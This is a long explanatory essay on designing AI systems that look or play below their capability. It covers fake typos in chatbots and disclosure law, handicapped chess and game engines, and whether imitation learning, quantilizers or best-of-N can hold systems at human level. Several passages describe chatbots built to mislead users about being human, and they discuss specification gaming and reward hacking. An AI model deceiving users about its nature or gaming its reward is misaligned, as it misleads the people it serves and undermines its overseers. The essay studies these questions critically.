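Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024), in *Imperfectly Human*, thought that what happened after an error might matter more than the error itself. In their main test, 518 people chatted with an agent that made two typing errors and corrected them, made the same errors and left them, or made none. One correction was typing "*help" after "helo". Only the corrected errors made the agent seem more human, by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers argue that a correction suggests a mind that monitors the conversation and cares about the impression it makes. When the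 agent left its errors uncorrected, 66 of 173 people failed to identify them, but excluding everyone who failed this check did not change the result.

In another experiment, 386 people watched an agent's greeting appear line by line. Bluvstein and colleagues told some that the agent was a chatbot and others that it was a new employee, and left the rest to guess. The table gives average ratings of humanness. The two teams used different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

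| Agent | No error | Error left in | Error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot (Bührke and colleagues) | 4.33 | 3.85 | not tested |
| Humanlike chatbot (Bührke and colleagues) | 6.50 | 5.76 | not tested |
| Live chat, identity not stated (Bluvstein and colleagues) | 3.45 | 3.50 | 4.07 |
| Greeting only, identity not stated (Bluvstein and colleagues) | 3.14 | not tested | 4.97 |
| Greeting only, described as a chatbot (Bluvstein and colleagues) | 2.53 | not tested | 3.25 |
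| Greeting only, described as a person (Bluvstein and colleagues) | 3.78 | not tested | 5.30 |

The corrected error had a much larger effect when people saw only a greeting (1.8 points) than when they had a live chat (0.6 points). After a whole conversation, people had other evidence to go on, so a company should expect an effect closer to 0.6 points.

Uncorrected errors did harm in one experiment and had no effect in the other, perhaps because users held different beliefs about the agent. People who know they are using software will blame a misspelling on its developers, while people who are unsure can attribute it to someone typing in a hurry. This explanation would also fit the Turing-test results, in which the language model that made the most spelling errors was the hardest to identify. Nobody has yet tested it by varying both disclosure and uncorrected errors in the same experiment.

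Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication at the University of Michigan, says that a typo can now show that the writer cared enough to write the message personally (Hindi, 2026, *In an age of AI, do typos signal authenticity?*). Companies already sell tools that fake this signal. The mildest setting of Sinceerly, which disguises AI-written emails, typically puts a typo in the first sentence (ISPR, 2026, *Sinceerly uses AI to make your AI-generated emails seem more human*). If many people use such tools, typos will soon stop being evidence that someone wrote a message personally.

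Making a chatbot seem human can also protect a company from the effects of the chatbot's real mistakes. *Artificial Normality* (Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which minor errors seemed more normal when the chatbot appeared more human, so users were less inclined to look for a cause and their satisfaction fell less. Earlier chatbots used a similar trick in contests, where they were given an excuse for their errors. In customer service, this may harm users, because a customer who doesn't wonder why the chatbot got one detail wrong may not check the others.

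### Interface design or deception

Defenders of Duplex's fillers point out that "um" holds the speaker's turn and softens a request, and Quartz argues that a caller who never hesitates can sound a bit creepy. The NESS (2018), a sceptics' blog, doubted that the purpose was deception and accepted Google's explanation that it wanted people to feel comfortable with an automated service. Designers also have reasons to slow a system down besides making it seem human. Tan and colleagues cite research in which a well-presented pause made people better at telling good advice from bad.

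Critics reply that the receptionist was at ease partly because she falsely believed she was talking to a person. Tufekci called this "straight up, deliberate deception", and others, quoted in Speech Technology's *Google's Duplex Lets a Bot Be Your Voice*, called the fillers "deception by design". Google's good intentions don't fully answer this criticism, because a designer can mean to help and still choose a method that works by misleading people. The false belief can also harm users. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people revealed more personal information to a chatbot when they thought it was human.

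Both sides can agree that a company should say when the caller is a machine. They may still disagree about whether the flaws are harmless once it has. Bluvstein and colleagues think that companies can be honest and still benefit from the flaws, and their figures partly support them. A corrected error raised the humanness rating by 0.72 points when people knew that the agent was a chatbot and by 1.83 points when they had to guess, so more than half of the latter effect depended on not knowing.

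Even the effect that remains after users are told they are dealing with a machine is questionable. The rating included whether the agent would get a joke and whether it ever got tired, and a typo like "esle" is no reason to believe either more strongly. Viewers also expected the agent that corrected itself to be more helpful, though its ability to help was the same. Tan and colleagues' participants knew throughout that they were using an AI, but many still took a delay set by a timer as a sign that it was thinking. Telling people that they are dealing with a machine doesn't correct false beliefs about how hard it is working or how well it understands them.

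### What the law requires

California was early to regulate undisclosed bots with Senate Bill 1001, which has applied since July 1, 2019. The law forbids using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. A shop whose bot faked typing errors might therefore argue that it did not break the law because everything the bot told customers about the goods was true. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable. The law covers only automated online accounts, so a telephone call like Duplex's appears to fall outside it.

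A second California law, Senate Bill 243, has applied to companion chatbots since January 1, 2026. The operator must give a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. If the operator knows the user is a minor, it must repeat the notice at least every three hours by default. The law exempts bots used only for customer service.

The European Union's rule is much broader and applies even when no one intends to deceive. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026).

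The EU did not postpone this duty. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, an amending law published in July 2026 deferred only the transparency duty in Article 50(2). That duty requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Systems already on the market before August 2 have until December 2, 2026 to comply, and from that date both duties apply to all systems.

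The European Commission's non-binding guidelines are fairly strict about what counts as disclosure. Mondaq's *Using AI In Your Business?* explains that a chatbot should identify itself as AI in its opening message and a voice assistant at the start of a call, and that a label such as "your assistant" is too vague. An AI agent must also name the person or business it acts for. Duplex's 2018 calls, as Google played them, would not meet these guidelines if made to a European salon today.

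Providers need not tell users they are dealing with an AI when that is already obvious, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. In the Commission's examples, reported in Mondaq's *Is It A Bot?*, a computer-controlled character in a single-player game needs no notice, but a help-desk chatbot does if users might mistake its replies for a person's. Article 50 does not ban pauses, fillers or typing errors, so a provider that makes the required disclosure can still add them, even those that give a false impression of effort.

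### A rule for designers

A designer can settle most cases by drafting an honest notice before adding the flaw. The notice should state that users are dealing with a machine, what the flaw is and why it is there. A flaw that would still work on someone who had read the notice makes the product easier to use and can stay, but one that would work only on someone who hadn't read it is concealing something and should be removed.

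An "um" that covers real processing time still works when users are told about it, because callers who know what it means still learn that an answer is coming. A pause that gives people time to think before they accept advice also works, provided that its purpose is shown on the screen. A nine-second wait added to make a reply seem thoughtful doesn't, because telling users about it would mean admitting that the reply was ready sooner. A deliberate typo followed by a correction fails for the same reason.

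## Weakening a game program so that people can beat it

People who play chess against a computer usually pick its level from a menu, so disclosure is rarely an issue. The hard part is the size of the handicap. Chess players have Elo ratings, numbers for playing strength from which anyone can calculate the score to expect between two players. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The expected score of player A against player B is

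*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

where *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> are their ratings. Suppose a player rated 1500 meets an engine (a chess-playing program) rated 3600. The difference is 2,100 points, 10<sup>5.25</sup> is about 178,000, and the expected score is about 0.0000056, or 6 in a million. If all of that came from draws, the player would get one draw in about 89,000 games. At ten minutes a game, day and night, it would take some 20 months.

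Against an opponent rated 1552, the same player can expect a score of 1 / (1 + 10<sup>0.13</sup>), or about 0.43. Many people enjoy playing a slightly stronger opponent like this, so the designer has to weaken the program by about 2,050 points.

Nobody can check the figure of 6 in a million. To check it, a person would have to play the engine until they had at least a handful of draws and wins, according to the FAQ of Stockfish, a free engine and one of the strongest in the world. The FAQ also warns that ratings from different groups of players can't be compared, because each group has its own reference point. A designer therefore has to weaken the program and then measure it against people, rather than subtract 2,050 from its published rating.

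### Less search

A conventional engine tries its own possible moves, then the opponent's replies, then its replies to those, and scores each position it reaches. It then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. A search's depth is the number of single turns it looks ahead, so finding a checkmate in five moves takes a depth of nine. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes limiting the depth as the usual way to weaken an engine. The chess site Lichess offered eight computer opponents made this way.

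Limiting search depth takes little computation, and a designer can adjust it with one number, but the program's mistakes differ from a person's. A plain search to depth four finds every trap that closes within four turns, however obscure, but misses even familiar traps that close on the fifth. A club player, by contrast, may follow a well-known attack for ten turns and then leave a knight where a bishop on the far side of the board can take it. This difference helps explain Mick West's complaint, quoted on Slashdot, that programs with limited computation make mistakes no human would.

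A depth setting only roughly describes what a real engine will examine. Unlike a plain search, Stockfish discards most moves early and follows a few important ones, such as checks, beyond the set depth. With a deep enough search, it considers about 1.5 moves per turn out of the 20 to 40 available.

### Random error among good moves

A designer can also let the engine find several good moves and sometimes play one that isn't the best. Stockfish's Skill Level setting does this and also limits search depth. It runs from 0 to 20, and at 20 the engine plays at full strength.

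1. The user sets a level or asks for an Elo rating between 1320 and 3190. The code published by Stockfish converts a rating into a level from 0 to 19 with a fitted curve: ((37.2473*e* − 40.8525)*e* + 22.2943)*e* − 0.311438, where *e* = (rating − 1320)/1870. A rating of 1500 becomes level 1.49.
2. The engine looks for the four best moves instead of one and scores each of them. The extra work is itself a handicap. In tests reported in Stockfish's *Useful data*, searching for four moves at once cost about 199 Elo points.
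3. The engine makes its choice when the search completes a depth of 1 plus the level, rounded down. At level 1.49, that is depth 2.
4. It calculates a weakness, *w* = 120 − 2 × level, as a port of the rule to Japanese chess, *rshogi-core 0.1.1*, also shows. It also takes the gap between the best and worst of the four scores, up to a maximum of one pawn, and calls this *δ*.
5. It adds a bonus to each move's score: [*w* × (best score − this move's score) + *δ* × *r*] / 128. Here *r* is a random whole number from 0 up to just below *w*, drawn afresh for each move.
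6. It plays the move with the highest total.

The bonus has a fixed part and a random part, according to a comment in the code that amchess quotes in the forum post *Stockfish randomicity*. The fixed part shrinks the differences between the moves' scores, and the random part can then change their order. At level 0, *w* is 120, so the fixed part cancels 120/128 of each move's disadvantage. If the worst candidate is a full pawn behind the best, only a sixteenth of a pawn remains, and the random part can add up to 0.93 of a pawn. If only these two moves are compared, the worse one scores higher about 44% of the time at level 0 and about 10% of the time at level 19.

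The same arithmetic shows where the rule departs from human play. Suppose one move saves the queen and another loses it for nothing, a difference of about nine pawns. At level 0, the losing move beats the saving one in about 8% of such comparisons. From level 3 upwards it never does, because the fixed part leaves a difference larger than the random part can make up. People do lose queens at every level short of mastery, but mostly when the threat is hard to notice. The random part of the rule depends on the size of a mistake, not on how easy it is to see.

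A menu setting of 1500 may not match the strength of a person rated 1500 on Lichess, because Stockfish's developers based the ratings on games against another engine, Stash. Stockfish's *UCI & Commands* gives the speed of play as two minutes a side plus one second a move.

Tests at full strength can also miss faults in code that runs only when a handicap is on. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026) reproduces a report of one such fault in Stockfish. In some endgames the engine orders its moves by a table of known results instead of by score. The gap in step 4 could then be negative, which made the engine crash or return an illegal move. The developer who found the fault triggered it with the rating set at 2900.

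In games of physical skill, the designer can instead apply random error to the execution and leave the decision alone. West's first commercial game was a snooker simulation, and Isegoria's *The AI’s Too Good* (2009) quotes his account of it. The program picked the most valuable ball it could pot, and it never missed because it had every ball's exact position. For the easy mode, West added a random error to the angle of the shot. This imitates an unsteady hand fairly well, but a beginner also chooses the wrong ball, which the program never did. Towards the end of the project, the client complained that the AI was "too good".

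### Limits on reaction time and action rate

Chess players take turns, so a program gains little from fast reactions. In a real-time game it can win on speed alone, so a designer who wants a contest of judgement has to limit how fast it reacts and acts. Two research programs made such limits famous, and players argued over both.

Google DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which each player commands dozens of units at once. DeepMind capped the program at 600 actions a minute over any five seconds, with lower caps over longer periods, down to 300 over a full minute. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, five games to none each. DeepMind pointed out that it averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent, and took about 350 milliseconds to react.

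Critics replied that averages were the wrong thing to compare. A professional's count includes many repeated clicks that change nothing, while nearly all of AlphaStar's actions had a purpose. The cap also allowed bursts. A limit of 600 actions a minute over five seconds allows 50 actions, and the program could use most of them in the second or two that decided a battle. Its rate rose above 1,000 actions a minute in fights, with perfect aim. It also saw everything visible on the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around. Komincz won a later exhibition game against a version that had to use the camera, though that version had also had less training.

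DeepMind tightened the limits for the version it entered anonymously on the game's public ladder in 2019. That version used the camera and could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. It still finished above 99.8% of ranked players, and Wünsch, who had advised DeepMind, judged the new conditions fair. The result is much better evidence of good strategy than the first matches were. However, the cap still allows a program to make all 22 actions in one second, a momentary rate of 1,320 a minute.

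OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. It chose an action on every fourth frame, and the game runs at 30 frames a second, so it was limited to 450 actions a minute. During 2018 OpenAI raised the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none.

People take about 200 milliseconds to respond to a signal they are waiting for. Critics objected that OpenAI Five reacted just as quickly to surprises. It received the positions and health of all visible units as exact numbers, so it never had to look at the right part of the screen. A fair limit would have to cover attention as well as speed, and attention is much harder to quantify. Someone trying to show that a program is the better strategist has to keep its speed and attention below human levels at every moment, but someone making an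 enjoyable opponent only needs players to feel that they had a chance.

Lars Lidén wrote his rules for shooting games with that second aim. Laird and Jamin's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Computer Games*, list all eleven. Several of them give the player time to react. An enemy should miss with its first shot, because sudden damage from nowhere feels like cheating. When it first sees the player, it should do something else before firing, such as run for cover. It should also warn the player before it attacks, particularly from behind, with a sound, a gesture or a remark such as "Gotcha!"

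Other rules keep the game exciting while reducing the danger to the player. Only a couple of enemies should attack at a time, as in a kung-fu film, while the rest appear to be reloading or changing position. Enemies should shoot a lot but aim badly. The weapons of computer-controlled characters in *Half-Life* had a spread of up to 40 degrees. At ten metres, a person half a metre wide takes up about three degrees, so if shots were distributed evenly from side to side at the widest spread, only about one in fourteen would be lined up with the person.

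Lidén also wanted designers to plan the weaknesses that players exploit. An enemy might stop moving before it attacks, react slowly to threats from behind, fumble while reloading, or occasionally walk into a trip mine that it knows how to avoid. Characters should announce what they are doing ("flanking!"), because players otherwise miss clever behaviour. Players who hear these announcements often credit the characters with intelligence they don't have. Speech can also make a real mistake look human. If a grenade bounces back to the feet of the character who threw it, the character looks less stupid if it shouts in alarm.

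Lidén's rules forbid cheating, such as letting an enemy know where the player is without seeing them, on the grounds that players can detect it and will then find the game unfair. In ACM Queue in 2004, Alexander Nareyek called cheating "absolutely acceptable" as long as players go on believing in the game. Both judge cheating by its effect on players, but they differ over how often a designer will get away with it.

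Lidén's tenth rule carries the same risk. Under this rule, enemies attack hard until the player is nearly dead and then become easier to kill, so that winning feels like a narrow escape. A player who knew about the rule would feel much less relief.

### Learning from human games

All these methods start with a strong program and weaken it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether the result plays like a weaker person. They took positions from real games and measured how often a program chose the move the person had played.

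They used games from Lichess, where the average player had a rating of about 1525. They sorted the games into nine groups by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900 in steps of 100, and drew 10,000 games from each for testing. They left out very fast games, moves by anyone with less than 30 seconds left, and the first ten turns of each game, which players often know by heart. That left about 500,000 positions in each group.

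Stockfish, tested at 15 limits on search depth, matched the human move between 33% and 41% of the time. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones. At depth 15, for example, it matched players in the 1900 rating group five percentage points more often than those in the 1100 group. The versions limited to depths 11, 13 and 15 differed considerably in strength but matched people almost equally often. Even for fairly weak players, the strongest version predicted moves best. Reducing the depth made Stockfish easier to beat, but it did not make it play more like weaker players.

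Researchers also weakened Leela, a free engine that learns by playing against itself, by using copies saved early in its training. Some commentators thought such engines had a more human style. The best version chose the same move as people 46% of the time, but each version matched players of every skill level about equally well, so none resembled players of a particular strength.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then built Maia, which uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but learns from human games. They trained nine separate models, one for each rating group, on 12 million games each. Given a position and the twelve turns before it, a model predicts the next human move. Maia does no search. Adding a small amount of search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, while including the recent moves raised it by about 3. The table lists some of the programs, each with its best result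 and the group of players that result is for. Leela's ratings are on its own internal scale.

| Program | Best match with human moves | Group it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, rated 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, rated 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela, rated 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |
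| Maia, trained on 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, trained on 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Maia did worst when the model trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, but its 46% accuracy still matched the best result of any other engine. Each model was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from, and its accuracy fell as players got stronger or weaker. Maia also predicted people's serious mistakes better than Leela did, although every program predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones.

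These figures are strong evidence that playing at a human's strength is different from making a human's errors. They measure less directly how human a program would seem overall. Suppose that in some position 60% of players choose move A and 40% choose move B. A program that always plays A will match 60% of them. One that plays A and B as often as people do will match only 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), even though it imitates them better. If B is a mistake, the program that always plays A also never makes it, which is one way a model can outplay the people it learned from. A designer who wants human errors should have the model choose each move with the probability it predicts, and should judge it by the pattern of its choices as well as by its match rate.

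Nine separate models also make an awkward set of difficulty levels, because one may find the right move in a position, the next one up may blunder, and the one above that may find it again. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced them with a single model, Maia-2, which takes both players' ratings as inputs. If people improve gradually, the probability of the correct move should generally rise steadily with the rating. In a random sample of positions, it did so 1% of the time with the original Maia models and 27% of the time with Maia-2. Maia-2 predicted human moves with an average accuracy of 53.25%, compared with 51.39% for the best of the original models they tested. Including the opponent's rating also allows it to reflect how people change their play against someone much stronger or weaker.

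### What the clock does to human play

The training data for all the Maia models left out time trouble, and their inputs didn't include the player's remaining time. Yet most online games are fast, and people play much worse as their time runs out, so a program that keeps playing equally well will seem like a different opponent in the last minute.

Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, measured how much information about the clock helps a model predict human moves. They trained two almost identical models on Lichess games, including very fast ones. One received both players' remaining time, the time control and the pace of recent moves, and the other received zeros instead. Across about 1.5 million positions from May 2026, the timing information raised the share of human moves predicted by only 0.73 percentage points, from 55.46% to 56.19%.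 The table shows where the gain came from and how long people and the models took over a move.

| Time left, as a share of starting time | Gain in accuracy from the clock | People's average thinking time | Predicted with the clock | Predicted without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 0.58 points | 4.5 s | 4.3 s | 5.2 s |
| 20–50% | 0.81 points | 4.5 s | 4.3 s | 5.5 s |
| 5–20% | 1.15 points | 2.4 s | 2.5 s | 4.2 s |
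| Under 5% | 2.45 points | 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 3.1 s |

The effect is clearer in the quality of the moves, which Dziwniel and Lu measured by how many centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) worse each move was than the one Stockfish preferred. People lost an average of 60 centipawns a move when they had plenty of time and 136 when they had less than 5% of their time left. In that last stage, the model without the clock lost 14.9 centipawns a move less than people did, or about 11%. With plenty of time, it played slightly worse than people. It had learned one average way of playing and used it however much time was left. The model with the clock was within 1.4 centipawns of people when time was shortest, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

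Positions that arise in time trouble may differ from others, so Dziwniel and Lu also changed the clock while keeping the positions the same. In positions where people had only seconds left, 11.6% of human moves were blunders. The model blundered on 11.4% with the true clock and on 9.0% with the clock changed to show ample time. The model without clock input blundered on 9.5%. This is good evidence that the clock itself causes the model's extra mistakes. But the measurements of move quality come from a single training run of each model, and no people played against either one.

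A larger version that used clock data beat Maia-3, the newest of the Maia models, by 1.34 points overall and by 4.92 in the worst time trouble. Giving it another position's clock data removed 4.3 points of the time-trouble lead. On the slower, unhurried positions that Maia-3 was built for, it led by only 0.42 points.

*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from the clock, 2.38 percentage points over all positions, and a further 5.24 from the last 20 moves of the game. Tang and colleagues had dropped earlier moves from Maia-2 because they thought the effect was small. Subtracting both gains from Otter's final accuracy of 55.23% leaves about 47.6% for the model without either input, well below Maia-2, which also uses only the current board. The comparison is rough because the test positions differ, but it suggests that the extra inputs partly made up for a weak starting model.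 For a model that is already good, the 0.73 points from Dziwniel and Lu's matched pair is probably a better estimate of the clock's benefit.

### How to test a weakened program

Testing should start with the program's average result, because a program that nobody can beat has failed. The tester should have it play people with known ratings, at the speed at which customers will play, and compare its score with the one the Elo formula predicts. When draws are rare, 200 games give a margin of error of about seven percentage points, or about 50 rating points. A thousand games reduce the margin to about 20 rating points. The average can hide uneven play, since a program that plays perfectly in half its games and resigns at once in the others will score 50% against almost anybody. The tester should also look at the results against stronger and weaker players separately, because a program with one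 exploitable habit may beat everyone except the players who find it.

To check the kinds of error the program makes, the tester needs positions that people of the intended strength faced in games not used to train it. The program should choose its moves exactly as it will in the finished product, including any random element. Its match rate should be highest for players of the intended rating and fall for both stronger and weaker ones. Its average loss per move and its blunder rate should be close to those of players at the intended rating. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg counted a move as a blunder if it reduced the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points, which is convenient because it excludes pawns lost in a game that is already decided.

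The tester should make these comparisons separately for easy and hard positions and for each stage of the clock. Dziwniel and Lu's model without a clock was too weak early and too strong late, and the two faults would partly cancel in an overall average. The split by difficulty would be needed for an engine with Stockfish's random rule, which may blunder as often as a beginner overall but do so in positions where no beginner would.

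A program can choose human moves at an inhuman pace, so its timing needs a separate test. In chess, the tester should compare the full distribution of the program's thinking times with people's, and separately check moves that need no thought. Dziwniel and Lu mention an earlier program, Allie, whose opponents on Lichess complained that it thought too long when it had only one reasonable move. In a real-time game, the tester should record the most actions the program takes in any one second, any five seconds and any minute, and compare each figure with the highest that good players reach. The tester should measure reaction time using events that the program could not expect, in a part of the map where a person would not have been looking.

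## Holding a system to human level by training it to imitate people

A system trained only to imitate people seems likely to perform no better than they do, because it is rewarded for predicting what a person would do next, mistakes included, and never for winning the game or solving the problem. If this reasoning held, a designer could keep a system at human level just by choosing whose behaviour it learned from. The chess model Maia was an attempt to do this. The designer would not have to add errors afterwards, and there would be no stronger program hidden underneath.

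### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on chess. They took about a billion games played on Lichess in 2023 and made three collections from them, limited to players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500 on Glicko-2, the variant of Elo that Lichess uses. They trained a model with 50 million weights on each collection to predict the next character in games written as text. The models were given no board, no rules and no sign of which moves were good. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

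A model like this gives a probability to each possible continuation, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how the program chooses among them. At temperature 1, the program picks each continuation with the probability the model gave it, so it reproduces people's blunders as well as their good moves. At temperatures near 0, it almost always picks the most likely one.

At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500, although Zhang and colleagues elsewhere put the 1000 model at about 1450. Even at 1450, it would be expected to score 93% against a player rated 1000, the highest rating in its training data. The 1500 model did not surpass the highest rating in its own.

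The comparison with people is indirect. Each model played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, whose ratings Zhang and colleagues had estimated from games against Maia. The margin of error on those ratings was about 45 to 60 points, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of 450 points.

### Low temperature as a majority vote

Suppose a system perfectly copies three players who find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time and who each supply a third of the games. It plays every move with the average of their probabilities, so it finds the best one 40% of the time. An average can't exceed its largest member, so at temperature 1 a perfect copy can't beat its best teacher, and to this extent the original argument is right.

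Lowering the temperature changes the result. The usual rule raises each move's probability *p* to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of move *i* = *p*<sub>i</sub><sup>1/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>j</sub><sup>1/*T*</sup>

Lowering the temperature *T* makes the model choose common moves more often and rare ones less often. As *T* approaches 0, it chooses only the most popular move, as if the players had voted. Zhang and colleagues proved that if this vote outperforms the best individual player, the model will too at every temperature below some threshold.

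Suppose people find the best move in a position 40% of the time and play each of six other moves 10% of the time. Always choosing the most common move then gives the best move every time, but if 60% of people make the same mistake, it gives that mistake every time. The table shows how often the model plays the best move in each case.

| Temperature | Errors scattered over six moves | Everyone who errs makes the same mistake |
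|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

When a system learns from many people, their independent errors cancel out, but the errors they share remain and become more frequent. A single teacher's random slips also cancel out, because the teacher repeats the right move but not the slips.

The chess models behaved much as this account predicts. Against Stockfish's lowest level, the 1000 model chose the same move as full-strength Stockfish 22.6% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 29.6% of the time at 0.001. The lower temperature improved its winning chances by an average of only 2.15 percentage points a move, but by much more in a few positions, presumably those where weak players tend to blunder.

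Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because stronger players vary less in their choices, which leaves less for a vote to correct. Moves became less varied as the rating limit rose, at least in positions common enough to measure. But three collections of games are not much evidence, and most middlegame positions were too rare to include. A small model that can't see the board might also be unable to play much above 1500. Training a larger model on the same games would help distinguish these explanations.

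### Teachers who know different things

The proof that a perfect copy can't beat its best teacher assumes that all the teachers face the same questions equally often, but people write about different subjects. Lawyers write mostly about law and cryptographers mostly about codes, so a model that copies both learns each subject mainly from people who know it. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues call this skill selection in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025).

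Suppose, using invented figures, that each of two experts is right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, an average of 60%. If each writes nine-tenths of the text on their own subject and the other expert writes the rest, a model that imitates this text perfectly will be right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of the time. It therefore outperforms both experts at temperature 1, without any vote.

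Abreu and colleagues tested such effects by fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on text by simulated experts about invented people and places. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest in different ways, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at the lowest temperature, but only about 20% at temperature 1. When experts wrote mainly about what they knew, the model could reach high accuracy even though each expert knew only a small fraction of the facts. A model may also work out facts that no single expert knows, for example by learning a person's birthplace from one expert and that town's language from another.

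The simulated experts made independent errors by design, and Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions. But skill selection doesn't depend on independent errors, so it is the greater obstacle to using imitation as a limit. Imitation reliably limits a system only if the system copies one person, or people who know much the same things, and samples at temperature 1. A language model trained on the writing of millions of people doesn't meet the first condition, and whoever runs it can break the second just by changing the temperature.

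It is less clear how far such a model can surpass people. A vote among weak players produced only a decent club player. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert.

### Quantilizers

Some designers want a system that does better than people but still behaves roughly as they do. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a formal method for this, which she called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work. A quantilizer needs a score for each action, a fraction *q*, and a base distribution *D*, which gives the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their probabilities under *D*. With *q* = 1 it imitates people, and as *q* approaches 0 it picks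 the highest-scoring action a person might conceivably take.

Taylor was concerned about actions that score well but cause harm that the score leaves out. Her guarantee is that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. The derivation is short:

1. The top fraction has total probability *q* under *D*. The quantilizer raises this total to 1, so it multiplies the probability of each action there by 1/*q* and reduces the rest to zero.
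2. No action's probability *Q*(*a*) can therefore exceed *D*(*a*)/*q*. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets less.)
3. Let *h*(*a*) be the harm from action *a*, which is never negative. Then Σ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*h*(*a*).

The designer doesn't need to know what *h* is, so the bound covers harms that nobody foresaw. For example, suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans for making money. One would crash the market, which does 1,000 units of harm, and the others are harmless. The harmful plan has the highest score because the score counts only profit.

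| Who chooses | Chance of the crash | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Maximizer | Certain | 1,000 |

A simple approximation, known as best-of-*N*, is to draw *N* answers from an imitative model and keep the one with the highest score. An answer can win only if it is among the *N* drawn, so its probability rises at most *N*-fold. Even so, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true quality first rises with *N* and then falls. As one remedy, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering the scores of atypical answers, since the scoring model is least reliable on those.

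Repeated use weakens Taylor's guarantee. A person takes an action from their own top tenth one time in ten, so they would do so six times in a row only once in a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 always picks from the top tenth, so it does this whenever it makes six separate decisions. If harm comes from the combination, expected harm can be up to 10<sup>6</sup> times the human level, instead of 10 times. The designer can restore the original bound by having the system rank whole sequences of actions, but the factor of 10 then covers all six decisions together, so the system will improve less on human choices.

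The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution is. If one ordinary human choice in 200 is disastrous, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may cause a disaster half the time without breaking the bound. Taylor identified a related problem that arises when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. A person's large gains and losses may cancel out, but a quantilizer could multiply the losses without multiplying the gains.

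Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the score can underrate an action. Without one, only pure imitation has a guarantee. He then tested quantilizers in three simulated games with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, when the real aim was to keep moving. In all three games, programs that maximized the score exploited it and did badly at the real task, while quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game of the three in which Taylor's guarantee applied. Carey's programs learned from a limited number of recorded human games, so they only approximated the ideal quantilizer.

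### Penalties for departing from an imitative model

After training a language model to imitate people by predicting human text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a fixed rule, another language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer. This creates optimization pressure towards whatever scores well, whether or not a person would do it.

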